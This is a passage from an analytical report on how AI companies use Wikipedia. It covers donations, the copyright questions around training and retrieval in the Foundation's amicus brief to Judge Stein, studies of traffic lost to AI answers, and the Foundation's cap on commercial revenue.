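The Foundation's better argument is that relying mainly on readers keeps Wikipedia free from "outside financial interests", as a spokesperson quoted in MyBroadband's *Truth about donating to Wikipedia* put it. This is a reason to keep asking for donations even in a good year, since the Foundation would need another source of income if it stopped. Enterprise couldn't fill the gap, because its profit in 2024–25 was about 2% of what donors gave.

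In January, Wales objected that donors weren't giving money to subsidise huge AI companies, but the Foundation's answer in December lists automated traffic among the reasons to donate. Both statements can be true, because companies that don't pay for Enterprise also send bots. As long as those companies scrape Wikipedia, its donors will cover part of the cost.

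## Does the law require AI companies to pay or give credit?

No law requires an AI company to pay for Wikipedia's text. Whether it has to give credit depends on what it does with the text and, in the United States, on questions that Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan had not answered by 11 November 2026. In October the Foundation asked Stein to treat training and retrieval differently. Under its proposal, companies could train freely on copied text, but a chatbot that reproduced a page in its answer would have to follow the page's licence.

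### When the licence applies

CC BY-SA is royalty-free. The Signpost quotes Enterprise's home page as promising "Zero Licensing Fees", since almost everything Enterprise delivers is under a Creative Commons licence.

The licence has two main conditions, credit and share-alike, but they apply only to uses that require permission under copyright law. Its own text exempts uses covered by an exception such as fair use.

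Copyright also doesn't protect facts, only the way an author expresses them. An AI company owes the volunteers no payment or credit when its chatbot says Jimmy Carter died on 29 December 2024, even if the chatbot took the date from their article. If the chatbot copies three paragraphs about his presidency, it is reproducing their writing, and the licence may matter. Many chatbot answers based on Wikipedia are probably closer to the first case, so they would need no credit however Stein rules.

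Even without fair use, a company could train a model on Wikipedia's text before it owed anyone credit. Wikipedia uses version 4.0 of the licence, which requires credit only from someone who shares the text with the public. A developer that downloads every article and trains a model on its own computers hasn't shared anything yet. The New York Times gave OpenAI no permission to copy its articles, so OpenAI needs fair use to justify copying them for training. For Wikipedia's text, the dispute starts later, when the company releases a model or the model answers a question.

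The law is unsettled on whether releasing a model counts as sharing the text it was trained on. If a court decided that a model was an adaptation of Wikipedia, a developer that published the model for download might have to credit Wikipedia and license the model under CC BY-SA. This could affect Meta and Mistral AI, which have released models for download. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers shares only the model's answers.

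Giving credit is easy, because volunteers agree under Wikipedia's terms of use that a link to the article is enough. The share-alike requirement is harder to meet. An AI company whose chatbot reworked a passage would have to offer the new version under the same licence, and a user who published that version in a company brochure would take on the same duties.

### Who could sue

Under US law, only someone who owns rights in a work can sue over its copying. Each volunteer holds the copyright in what they wrote, so the Foundation probably couldn't sue even if a chatbot copied whole articles without credit.

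A Wikipedia volunteer could in theory sue an AI company for copyright infringement. In 2008 a US appeals court held, in a dispute about model railway software, that breaking the conditions of a free licence can be infringement. But American authors must register a work with the US Copyright Office before they sue. If they register only after the copying began, they usually can't claim statutory damages, which are fixed sums that don't require proof of a loss. Few volunteers are likely to have registered their edits. Without statutory damages, they would have to show what the copying cost them or earned the copier, which is difficult for people who gave their text away.

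Many articles also have hundreds of authors, and someone who only corrected punctuation owns no copyright worth suing over. A company that broke the licence could automatically regain permission by fixing the violation within 30 days of discovering it.

News publishers are in a much stronger position than Wikipedia's volunteers. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft assert rights in 10.8 million works. They want damages for each article, which would total $8.1 billion at the usual legal minimum of $750 per work. OpenAI disputes the per-article count and the ownership and registration of millions of the articles. Even so, a threat of that size gives a company reason to negotiate, and the volunteers can't make a comparable threat.

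### How fair use works

US judges decide fair use case by case, by weighing four factors:

1. **The purpose and character of the use.** A commercial purpose counts against the copier. A "transformative" use, which serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original, counts in its favour.
2. **The nature of the original.** Factual works get less protection than novels or songs.
3. **The amount copied**, compared with the whole work.
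4. **The effect on the market** for the original, or on its value.

The main reason for calling training transformative is that it uses the copies to adjust a model's numbers, and nobody reads them. Copying whole articles normally counts against the developer, but courts have accepted complete copying when the new purpose required it. In 2015, the federal appeals court for New York approved Google's scanning of entire books for a search tool that displayed short extracts.

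Retrieval is harder to defend on the first factor, because the chatbot fetches an article about Carter to tell someone about Carter, which is the article's purpose. The software may copy the whole page into the model's input, even if the user sees only a sentence or two. A good enough answer can also replace a visit to the page.

The market factor fits Wikipedia awkwardly because its volunteers have no subscriptions or licence fees to lose, as a newspaper does. A company could argue that copying free text harms no market. The 2008 software ruling partly answers that argument, since the court recognised that people who publish under free licences gain economic benefits other than royalties, such as a better reputation. A chatbot that gives no credit takes away some of those benefits.

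Enterprise's contracts cover delivery of Wikipedia's text, so they are poor evidence of a market for permission to use it. The law professor Matthew Sag makes a similar argument about AI deals in general in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), which supports neither side. He argues that licences which grant access or avoid a lawsuit don't establish a broader market, and that licensing content at the scale of the internet is impossible.

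### What US courts have decided so far

In February 2025, a federal judge in Delaware rejected fair use in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. ROSS had copied Thomson Reuters' short summaries of legal points to train a legal search tool that competed with Thomson Reuters' service. Unlike ChatGPT, ROSS's tool did not generate text, so the ruling may not fully apply to ChatGPT.

Four months later, two judges in California ruled for AI developers on training. *AI and the Fair Use Defense* (Reese and Pardini, 2025) called both decisions groundbreaking. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training Claude on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge also ruled for the developer, but largely because the authors had presented little evidence of market harm. He thought authors with better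 evidence would often win, since a model can flood the market with competing works even if it never copies a sentence, a theory lawyers call market dilution.

The theory is controversial. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), filed in another training case, *In re Mosaic*, argues that copyright exists to prevent infringement, not creative competition. That seems right for ordinary cases, since a novelist can't sue a rival for writing faster. But no rival has ever read everyone's books and then written millions of times faster, and judges may decide that the difference in scale matters.

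In October 2025, Stein refused to dismiss authors' claims that ChatGPT's answers infringed their novels. In *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, Sag read the order as suggesting that even short summaries of popular fiction are very likely infringing unless fair use protects them. Wikipedia has thousands of articles with plot summaries. Overly strict rulings on what chatbots write could therefore hurt the Foundation, because the same rule could apply to its volunteers.

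A federal appeals court has since ruled in the ROSS case, and in October 2026 OpenAI argued that the ruling didn't fit its own case. Neither that ruling nor the two from California bind Stein, whose court is in a different appeals circuit. None of these rulings settled whether retrieval is fair use.

### The Foundation's brief

*In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* combines about a dozen lawsuits by authors and news organisations, including The New York Times. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Stein for summary judgment, a decision a judge can make without a trial when the important facts aren't in dispute.

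The Foundation filed its request on 29 October and attached a 5,831-word amicus brief, in which an outsider offers a court its views. Rijo (2026) reports in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* that the Foundation told Stein it could explain how a ruling would affect projects built on Creative Commons licences, and that its experience of building machine-learning tools gave it a more balanced view of fair use than either side's. It also argued that neither side had explored retrieval deeply. Rijo reasonably doubts this last claim, since both sides addressed retrieval in their filings.

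*Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion* (Wright, 2026) reports that the brief calls both sides' positions "overbroad". The Foundation doesn't want fair use to block efficient innovation or to be "a green light to snub licensing terms".

| Question | The Foundation | OpenAI and Microsoft | The publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is training fair use? | Likely yes | Yes | No |
| Is retrieval and reproduction in answers fair use? | Likely no | They defend it, and also argue that publishers gave implied permission | No, and they gave no permission |
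| Is scraping alone a copyright "use"? | No | OpenAI says it bypassed no paywalls and respected limits on crawling | Yes, OpenAI is liable for acquiring the copies |

### Training

The Foundation defends training partly for practical reasons. Language models help volunteers find vandalism, copyright violations and articles that need work, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Wikipédia defende meio-termo em disputa judicial entre New York Times e OpenAI* (2026). The Foundation fears that a ban on training with copyrighted text would leave open projects with fewer of these tools, since they couldn't afford to license millions of works.

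OpenAI goes further in describing training as harmless. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about one in 830,000. Even at that very low rate, a billion conversations would produce about 1,200 cases. The figure also doesn't measure how often ChatGPT repeats Wikipedia in particular. That rate may be higher, because models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data. Developers have used Wikipedia more intensively than ordinary web pages, and other websites copy it constantly.

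The US government supports OpenAI on training. The United States (2026) told Stein in September that it had a strong interest in a competitive AI industry. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* explains that the government wants courts to judge training separately from what a model shows the public. The Foundation relies on the same distinction, but uses it to argue for a limit on what chatbots can reproduce.

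The publishers argue that OpenAI and Microsoft copied whole articles to deliver news to readers, which is the articles' own purpose. They also say the defendants' own experts admitted that the models didn't need news content to learn general language skills, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). If so, the companies had less justification for using news content without permission. The Times says the California rulings don't apply to its case because the authors in those cases hadn't shown that AI answers competed with their books, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

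Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026) makes the most serious objection to the Foundation's position. It argues that a court weighing what society gains from AI models must also count what society loses if they weaken the sources they learned from, and it gives Wikipedia as a possible example. The Foundation shares this worry but blames the answers chatbots give rather than the training. That distinction is convincing when a chatbot looks up an article and rewrites it, but less so when a model answers from training alone. The user may then have just as little reason to open Wikipedia, yet under the Foundation's rule the company would normally owe no credit.

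Even so, the Foundation is probably right that training is likely to be fair use. The two California judges agreed, and the authors' evidence of market harm has weakened in Stein's court. In October he struck out a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing human ones. According to *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Albanese, 2026), OpenAI had complained that the study's author failed to disclose a funding conflict, which the author denies.

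### Retrieval

The Foundation objects to a chatbot's "copying and reproduction of expressive sources in responses to user queries". According to Folha de S.Paulo, it says services such as ChatGPT reproduce Creative Commons text without necessarily giving credit or following the share-alike condition. If reproducing the text isn't fair use, the company needs the licence and must meet both conditions.

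OpenAI says publishers have confused training with ChatGPT's separate browsing feature, and argues that websites gave implied permission for browsing. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* connects this argument to robots.txt, a file publishers can use to turn crawlers away. On this view, a publisher that could use the file this way but doesn't has agreed to let crawlers in.

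The publishers reply that copyright isn't an "opt out" system and that they did object, by setting terms of use, blocking bots and suing. An implied licence to use Wikipedia without credit would be even harder to find, because its volunteers already publish under an express licence that requires credit.

A better defence of retrieval is that search engines have copied web pages for decades and displayed short extracts. A chatbot that reads an article, gives two sentences of facts and links to the source does something similar. But MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) reports that the publishers quote Microsoft's own lead counsel as saying that chatbots "are actually designed to answer your question" rather than give a list of links.

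Both comparisons fit some answers. A one-line reply with a link is like a search result, while six paragraphs that closely follow a Wikipedia article are more like a copy. The Foundation's wording, "expressive sources", seems to allow the first kind, but it doesn't provide an easy test for answers in between. Stein's order about summaries of novels shows how difficult such a test would be. A simple ruling that all retrieval is or isn't fair use therefore seems both unlikely and undesirable.

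### Scraping

The Foundation's third argument is the most surprising, given how much it complains about scrapers. It told Stein that copying a web page shouldn't count as a copyright "use", and that a court should look instead at what the company does with the copy.

The position fits the Foundation's complaints, which are about overloaded servers. Copyright is a poor tool for protecting servers, since crediting authors doesn't reduce the bandwidth a scraper uses. Treating each automated copy as a possible infringement would also threaten search engines, web archives and researchers.

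The authors in the case disagree. In their motion for summary judgment, published by the Authors Guild (2026), they argue that OpenAI and Microsoft copied their works when first downloading them, before any training. The *Bartz* ruling partly supports them, because the judge there considered the pirated library separately from the training.

The wording of US law is also a problem for the Foundation. The Copyright Act gives owners control over making copies, and a downloaded page is a copy. A judge could easily find the download fair, as a step towards a fair purpose, but saying that it isn't a use is a bigger claim. Sag's argument is easier to accept. He would use the market factor to consider how OpenAI got its material, instead of treating the download as a distinct use, and says that lawful access may sometimes matter there.

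OpenAI says it took web pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of much of the web, used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' sites, and didn't bypass paywalls. The court hasn't decided whether this is true.

### What Stein has decided

Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs on 6 November. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the Foundation's brief among them as supporting neither party. Acceptance means only that Stein may consider the brief's arguments. Albanese counted 52 briefs at the October deadline, of which 26 supported the authors and publishers, 18 supported OpenAI and Microsoft, and eight were neutral.

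He had not ruled on fair use when Hendrix's article appeared on 11 November. The final written arguments were due on 6 November, with oral argument to follow.

The publishers' request for summary judgment covers only training, according to OpenAI's opposition. OpenAI's request also covers browsing. So if Stein agrees with the Foundation about retrieval, he would most naturally refuse OpenAI's request and leave the question for a trial. He could rule for the publishers without a request from them, but he would first have to give OpenAI notice and a chance to respond.

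### The rule in the European Union

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. Research organisations can do this for scientific research even if the owner objects. Wikipedia's licence, CC BY-SA, allows copying and doesn't reserve that right, so where the rule covers AI training, a developer probably owes Wikipedia neither money nor credit. How far it covers training is disputed. In November 2025 a Munich court held that it didn't cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised. The rule also doesn't allow a chatbot to republish the text it has analysed, so the chatbot would normally need the licence to reproduce a Wikipedia passage in an answer.

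### What each ruling would change

Under every likely ruling, copyright law would not require AI companies to pay the Foundation for the text, and any duty to give credit would be the same whether or not a company pays for Enterprise. The rulings could still change how much a company gains by paying.

**If training and retrieval are both fair use**, AI companies wouldn't need the CC BY-SA license for either, so US copyright law wouldn't require them to credit Wikipedia, whether or not they pay for its data. A paying company's contract could still require credit, but whether Enterprise's contracts already do isn't public. The Foundation would have good reason to add such a term, which it could enforce itself without needing a volunteer to sue.

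**If training is fair use but retrieval isn't**, the Foundation gets the result it wants. Any chatbot that reproduced Wikipedia's writing would have to credit it and follow share-alike. Enterprise's records include the licence and article details, which would make this a little easier for paying companies, but companies can add a link without paying. The bigger change would be in the price of other sources. If companies had to buy permission to use news articles in answers, Wikipedia, which is free to use with credit, would look cheap by comparison, and more companies might want a fast, reliable feed of it.

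**If neither is fair use,** developers would need permission to train on most of the internet, but they already have it for Wikipedia. Companies could keep training on Wikipedia whether or not they pay the Foundation, as long as they met the licence's conditions when they shared the results. They would then have to find out whether releasing a model counts as sharing Wikipedia's text, and developers of downloadable models would have the most to lose. Wikipedia would become more valuable as training data, but the Foundation couldn't charge for that directly because the free dumps would still be legal to use.

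**If Stein leaves some questions for trial**, AI companies will carry on as they do now, perhaps for years. Even a clear ruling would probably be appealed, and other American trial courts wouldn't have to follow it in the meantime. The parties could also settle, as Anthropic and the authors did in *Bartz*. Publishers and authors would probably get money from a settlement, but Wikipedia's volunteers still wouldn't know whether the law requires AI companies to credit them.

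## Are AI answers taking readers from Wikipedia, and can payments make up for it?

AI answers are almost certainly taking some readers from Wikipedia, but nobody has reliably measured how many. Human page views fell by about 8% in 2025 and by nearly 12% in the first five months of 2026. The most careful study so far estimates that Google's AI Overviews cut English Wikipedia's search visits by about 5%. Payments from AI companies could replace the donations lost readers would have made, but not the corrections they would have contributed or the new editors some would have become.

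### How Wikipedia turns readers into editors and donors

A student who searches Google for an old railway bridge may open the Wikipedia article about it, which has an edit button and, at certain times of year, a banner asking for money. Most visitors read and leave, but a few donate, and a few fix a mistake, enjoy it and come back to write more. These editors improve the articles, which helps the articles rank well in search results and brings in more readers.

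Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026), in *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, call this cycle a "knowledge loop". They write that by 2008 most of Wikipedia's traffic came from Google searches.

When a student reads in an AI answer above the search results that a bridge opened in 1874, the student doesn't visit Wikipedia and never sees its edit button or donation banner. Google began answering simple questions with Wikipedia's content in 2012, but AI Overviews cover far more of them. Fortune (2025) reported on a study that found overviews on 8% of one- or two-word searches, but on 60% of questions starting with "who", "what", "when" or "why", the kind people take to an encyclopedia.

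Wikipedia exists to spread knowledge, and the student did learn the date, so a lost visit isn't a failure in itself. The writer Molly White likewise isn't worried about people getting free knowledge in new ways, but she does worry that AI companies may benefit from projects like Wikipedia while "bleeding them dry".

The harm from a lost visit depends on how often visits lead to edits and donations. Tarkowski and Valdelli acknowledge that nobody has tried to measure precisely what Wikipedia gains from this cycle. If Wikipedia lost 10% of its readers, it might lose 2%, 10% or 20% of its new editors.

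### What the 8% figure measures

Marshall Miller, a senior director of product at the Foundation, announced in October 2025 that human page views from March to August were roughly 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. According to Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise*, the Foundation found the decline when it reclassified that traffic with improved bot detection, after discovering that disguised bots had inflated its count of human readers in May 2025.

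If the Foundation didn't also apply the new bot detection to its 2024 data, the 8% fall may be too high. Suppose it counted 100 human views in 2024, three of which came from disguised bots, and 92 in 2025 after removing all the bots. Human views would appear to have fallen by 8%, when they actually fell from 97 to 92, or about 5%.

The year chosen for comparison matters too. Movement Insights, the Foundation's data team, publishes these monthly page views for all Wikimedia sites:

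| Year ending in June | Monthly page views |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 16.0 billion |
| 2020 | 16.9 billion |
| 2021 | 17.4 billion |
| 2022 | 16.8 billion |
| 2023 | 18.1 billion |
| 2024 | 19.4 billion |
| 2025 | 18.0 billion, before a planned correction |

On these figures, traffic fell in 2025 from a record high but stayed above its 2022 level. But Christophe Henner, a former chair of the Foundation's board, wrote in a January 2026 essay that page views had fallen 9% since 2016, while the internet had grown by 83%. He may have used corrected data or counted different sites. Traffic can appear to have grown or declined over the past decade depending on how many bots the Foundation fails to recognise.

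Tarkowski and Valdelli report that human traffic to Wikipedia in the first five months of 2026 was on average 11.7% lower than a year earlier. If that came on top of an 8% fall in 2025, traffic was about 19% below its 2024 level. Wikipedia had 12.4 billion human page views in May 2026, the fewest in any month since the Foundation began collecting this data in 2015. That is 400 million a day, 21% below the average of about 508 million that the Pew Research Center calculated for the past decade. The older figures probably include more unrecognised bots, but it would take a great many to account for that gap.

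Page views also can't show why people stayed away. Miller blamed both generative AI and social media. Some of the decline may have started before AI Overviews or ChatGPT existed. DataReportal's *Digital 2025* cites estimates from the analytics company Semrush that Wikipedia lost 16.5% of its monthly users between March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and March 2025. The Foundation's page views rose for most of those three years, so one of the two sources must be incomplete, unless the remaining users each viewed many more pages.

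DataReportal also found that most of the 50 largest information websites had lost traffic, so Wikipedia probably didn't cause its own decline. News publishers have lost even more. Brandsit's *AI is taking readers away from Wikipedia* cites data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that search traffic fell by 22% over two years for large publishers and by 60% for small ones.

The loss seems concentrated in search. Tarkowski and Valdelli write that search engines' share of Wikipedia's human traffic fell from 48% to 36% between 2022 and 2025, and that a 22% drop in visits from Google explains virtually all of the overall decline. These figures don't quite agree, because a 22% drop in Google visits alone would have left search with about 42% of the traffic. The decline in search's share is plausible, but the figures may come from different measurements.

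### What the studies found

The simplest way to study Google's AI Overviews is to track what people click. Tarkowski and Valdelli cite Pew research in which Google users were half as likely to click a search result when an AI summary appeared, and only 1% clicked a link inside the summary. The summaries may not explain the whole difference, because Google shows them more often for full questions than for one-word searches, and people who ask a factual question may be less likely to click anyway.

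Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) make a better comparison in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, months before it introduced them in most other countries. The researchers compared monthly visits from search engines to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with those to the German versions of the same articles. They then did the same with French.

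Suppose an article on volcanoes got 1,000 search visits a month in English and 100 in German before May 2024, and 900 and 95 afterwards. The German version lost 5%, which stands in for what would have happened to the English one without AI Overviews. The English article should then have had 950 visits, so its 900 is about 5% too few. The researchers' model makes this comparison for all the articles together:

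**expected search visits = exp(article's usual level + month effect + β × English after April 2024)**

Each language version has its own usual level, and both share the same month effect. The last term applies only to English articles from May 2024 onwards. In the German comparison, β was −0.0561, which is a fall of 5.45% (exp(−0.0561) − 1). The French comparison gave a fall of 4.82%.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that Google's AI overviews reduce search visits to Wikipedia by 100 million a month. The estimate averages the effect over all searches, including those by readers outside the United States and those for which Google showed no overview, so the effect on searches that did show one is probably much larger. It also leaves out the other articles those visitors would have opened through links between Wikipedia's pages, which account for about 40% of the site's traffic.

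The result assumes that English and German search traffic would otherwise have moved together. The researchers found that it still holds if the two drifted apart for unrelated reasons after May 2024, by up to 40% of the largest such change before then. The limit for French is 35%, and both margins are fairly small. Using Japanese for comparison over a shorter period, the researchers found a fall of 16.5%, three times as large. They consider Japanese a poorer match, but the difference shows that the estimate depends heavily on the comparison language.

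An April 2026 version of the study estimated the loss at about 15% of all page views, but its method makes that figure unreliable. It compared English articles with versions in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, and measured the change in the number of views instead of the percentage change. The average English article had 1,458 views a day and the average Portuguese one 102. If both lost 10% for a reason unrelated to AI Overviews, English would lose 146 views and Portuguese 10, and the method would count the difference as an effect of the overviews. In percentage terms, English views fell by 17% in that sample, while Indonesian views fell by 27% and Hindi views by 38%, although Google hadn't yet introduced overviews in Indonesia or India.

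Google rejects even the lower estimate. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the measure of search visits.

If the 5% estimate is right, AI Overviews in the United States probably explain only a small part of the 8% fall. English Wikipedia gets roughly 7 billion page views a month, and 100 million visits are less than 2% of that. The Foundation also compared March to August 2025 with the same months of 2024. Americans already had AI Overviews for most of the 2024 period, so its figures already included some of the loss. The spread of overviews to other countries and the growing use of chatbots could explain more of the fall, but the study doesn't measure either.

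Padilla, Lam, Hollenbeck and Lambrecht found that Wikipedia appeared unaffected by chatbots in 2023, according to UCLA Anderson Review. They suggested that a model that invents facts can't replace an authoritative source. Chatbots have since become more accurate and can look facts up, so they are probably better substitutes for Wikipedia now.

*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) did find an effect, and it is the one study here that also covers editing. It compared articles similar to what ChatGPT could write with articles that ChatGPT couldn't imitate as well. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, new and popular articles of the first kind lost more views and more edits than the others. This comparison can't show how much Wikipedia lost overall, because it measures only the difference between the two groups. Both studies could be right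 if ChatGPT drew people away from certain articles in 2023 without noticeably changing the total.

### A broken cycle, or a manageable loss?

Tarkowski and Valdelli take the most pessimistic view in their paper. Tarkowski works for Open Future, a European think tank, and Valdelli for Wikimedia CH, the Swiss Wikimedia organisation, which commissioned the paper. They wrote it to win support for a plan, and they use other people's figures rather than new measurements.

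They argue that search engines took Wikipedia's content but sent readers back, while AI companies take it and send back very little. They fear that Wikipedia will become a "dark commons", a source that AI systems depend on but the public no longer sees. They point to Stack Overflow, where the number of new questions fell by more than 75% after AI coding tools appeared, and write that the same will happen to Wikipedia if it doesn't act.

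Elisabet Carrera, who runs Wikimedia Norge, is similarly worried. She says in Digi.no's *KI-søk kan true Wikipedias modell* (2026) that AI search undermines Wikipedia's model.

In an AFP interview, Jimmy Wales described the fall in Wikipedia's traffic as meaningful but not a disaster (*Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, Digital Journal, June 2026).

The comparison with Stack Overflow seems overdone. Stack Overflow depends on its users' questions, so when people stop asking, programmers have nothing new to answer. A Wikipedia article doesn't immediately get worse when people stop reading it. Wikipedia's traffic has also fallen by perhaps a fifth in two years, which is serious but far less than Stack Overflow's 75% decline.

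Wales has better reason to be calm about money than about editing. The Foundation had record revenue in 2024–25, even though page views fell by about 7%. A shortage of new editors would take longer to notice, because experienced volunteers can keep a site running for years after recruitment slows.

Tarkowski and Valdelli call Enterprise an important precedent but say payment is "only a first step". By 2030, they want the Wikimedia movement and publicly controlled AI projects to run their own AI services, which would send people back to Wikipedia to read, edit and donate. They also want companies that use the content on a large scale to commit to giving credit and contributing back. According to Open Future's *Launch of Mosaic*, supporters launched a programme with these aims on 25 July 2026 at Wikimania, the movement's annual conference.

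The second aim will be difficult because everyone already has permission to use the text. The first avoids that problem, but it requires people to choose Wikipedia's AI service over ChatGPT or Google, whose owners have far more money to spend.

### Donations

Money from AI companies can replace money from readers, but Enterprise doesn't yet earn enough to replace much of it. If the Foundation's donations and grants, $187.6 million in 2024–25, fell in proportion to page views, an 8% drop in views would cost it $15 million a year, nearly four times Enterprise's profit. Enterprise would have to more than double its revenue, to about $20 million, to cover the loss. Amazon reportedly pays The New York Times at least that much, so the target isn't unrealistic, though the Foundation has much less bargaining power.

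The actual loss would probably be smaller than $15 million. A chatbot can most easily replace Wikipedia for people who open it once a month to check a date, and they seem less likely to donate than people who regularly spend hours reading it. The Foundation can also email previous donors, even if they haven't visited lately.

Wikipedia also loses less money than a commercial publisher does when a reader leaves. Its donations and grants work out at about 87 cents per thousand page views. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a publisher with advertising would earn between $9 and $31 from the same number of views.

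### New editors

The Foundation can't buy new volunteers with Enterprise's revenue. If it paid people to write articles, they would be staff, and Wikipedia would become a different kind of project. But it can spend the money on making editing easier. If visits fall by 10%, the share of visitors who become editors has to rise by about 11% to produce as many new editors as before. Better tools for beginners might achieve that for a while, but they would have to keep improving every year that traffic kept falling.

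Losing readers may also discourage Wikipedia's existing editors. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier research on this, including a 2011 study by Zhang and Zhu. When the Chinese government blocked Wikipedia in 2005, people in Taiwan, Hong Kong and elsewhere could still edit the Chinese edition, but they lost much of their audience. Zhang and Zhu found that these editors' contributions fell by about 43% on average.

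That is strong evidence that volunteers care about having an audience. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a gradual decline in readership, because the block removed a large share of readers almost overnight. The block also cut the remaining editors off from many of the people they had worked with, which could have discouraged them even if every reader had stayed.

### Corrections from readers

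Many readers who never become regular editors still fix a wrong date or report a mistake. If a chatbot repeats the wrong date, the user may not notice its source. Someone who spots the error will probably correct the chatbot, and that correction may reach the AI company but not Wikipedia.

Losing readers delays corrections most in obscure articles. Suppose an article about a small town gets 1,000 visits a month, and one visitor in 2,000 would notice and fix a particular mistake. The mistake would last two months on average. If AI answers reduced visits by 30%, it would last nearly three. In an article with a million visits a month, someone would still fix the mistake within hours.

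The Foundation could pay for software that looks for errors, but software can't easily replace a resident who knows that the town's library closed last year. Tarkowski and Valdelli suggest that AI companies could also help by sharing data on what people ask, which answers get low ratings and where Wikipedia's coverage is thin. Volunteers could use the data to decide which articles to check first. A company might find this cheaper than a bigger payment, though it would have to protect its users' privacy and might not want competitors to see the data.

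### Do paying companies give credit?

Besides seeking payment from AI companies, the Foundation said in its October 2025 announcement that chatbots, search engines and social platforms using Wikipedia's content should encourage more people to visit the site. In its November appeal, it also asked AI developers to credit the people whose work their systems use. The Signpost reported that Bernadette Meehan, who became chief executive in January 2026, has also complained that AI companies often use Wikipedia without clear attribution.

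Paying for Enterprise doesn't guarantee that a company credits Wikipedia. Google has been a customer since 2022, yet Brandsit cites an analysis of about 14,000 chatbot conversations in which 92% of answers from Google's Gemini had no clickable source. Many of those answers may not have used Wikipedia, and some needed no source, so the figure doesn't measure how often Gemini fails to credit Wikipedia. Google's AI Overviews do display links, often to Wikipedia.

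Perplexity, another customer, shows numbered links beside its answers, but it did so long before its payments to the Foundation became public. No published study compares how customers credited Wikipedia before and after they signed their contracts, and the contract terms are secret.

Better attribution would also bring back few readers on its own. If only 1% of people click a link inside an AI summary, a million answers that credit Wikipedia would produce about 10,000 visits. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found a net loss of search visits to Wikipedia, even though it is among the sources that AI summaries cite most. A visible credit may still help with donations, because people are more likely to give to Wikipedia if they know they are using it. But it would have to persuade them to open the article to help with editing and corrections.

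## Do the deals threaten Wikipedia's independence or its volunteers?

At their present size, the deals give no AI company much power over Wikipedia. Enterprise supplied about 4% of the Foundation's revenue in 2024–25, and the Foundation could lose every customer without cutting anything important. The Foundation's rules would protect it less well if that share grew several times over, mainly because they don't limit how much revenue may come from a single company. Volunteers disagree about the deals, and too few have commented publicly to show what most think.

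### What the rules require

The Wikimedia Foundation's Board set out principles for Enterprise's income in October 2021, when the service launched. The Foundation's *Commercial Sales and Contracts Policy*, last updated on 28 May 2025, made them a formal rule. No more than 30% of the Foundation's revenue in a fiscal year may come from commercial sales, including Enterprise and the merchandise shop. According to the Foundation's 2024–25 report on Enterprise, the limit is meant to keep most of its funding coming from small donations.

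The Foundation received $205.4 million that year, so the limit was about $62 million, more than seven times the $8.3 million that Enterprise earned.

The real ceiling is higher, because extra income from Enterprise also raises the total. The Foundation's other income was about $197 million. If that stayed the same, Enterprise's income *x* (in millions) would have to satisfy:

**x ≤ 0.30 × (197 + x)**

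This allows about $84 million. Each dollar of lost donations lowers the limit by about 43 cents. If Enterprise were earning $60 million and the Foundation's other income fell by a third, the limit would drop to about $56 million, and the Foundation would be over it without having signed a new contract. Under the policy it couldn't seek more commercial income, but there is no procedure for getting back under the limit. The limit is therefore weakest when donations are falling, which is also when the Foundation would find it hardest to refuse a customer's requests.

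The Foundation also reviews the human rights risks of selling to each company that wants the paid service. A firm that builds censorship software for a government might fail, for example, although it could still download the free dumps. The Foundation doesn't appear to have published how many companies it has turned away, so outsiders can't judge how strict the review is.

The Board of Trustees gets advance notice of some contracts, usually with seven business days to comment. The Foundation's staff decide which contracts qualify. The policy lists large sums, unusual terms and risks to the Foundation's reputation as examples of reasons to notify the board, but it sets no dollar threshold and doesn't require a vote. The trustees could presumably stop a contract they disliked, since they appoint the chief executive. But they would have to know about it first, and staff might never notify them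 of a series of medium-sized contracts with the same company.

### What if one customer became very large?

The 30% cap applies to total commercial income, not to each customer separately. If Enterprise earned $80 million, just under the ceiling, and one customer paid $50 million of it, that customer would supply 18% of the Foundation's revenue. The $50 million would equal nearly half of the Foundation's staff costs in 2024–25.

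Open Future's *Wikimedia Enterprise* (2021), written when the service launched, warned that too much commercial money could create this kind of dependence. Its example was the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, which relies on a single commercial partner, Google. Google pays to be Firefox's default search engine and also makes a competing browser.

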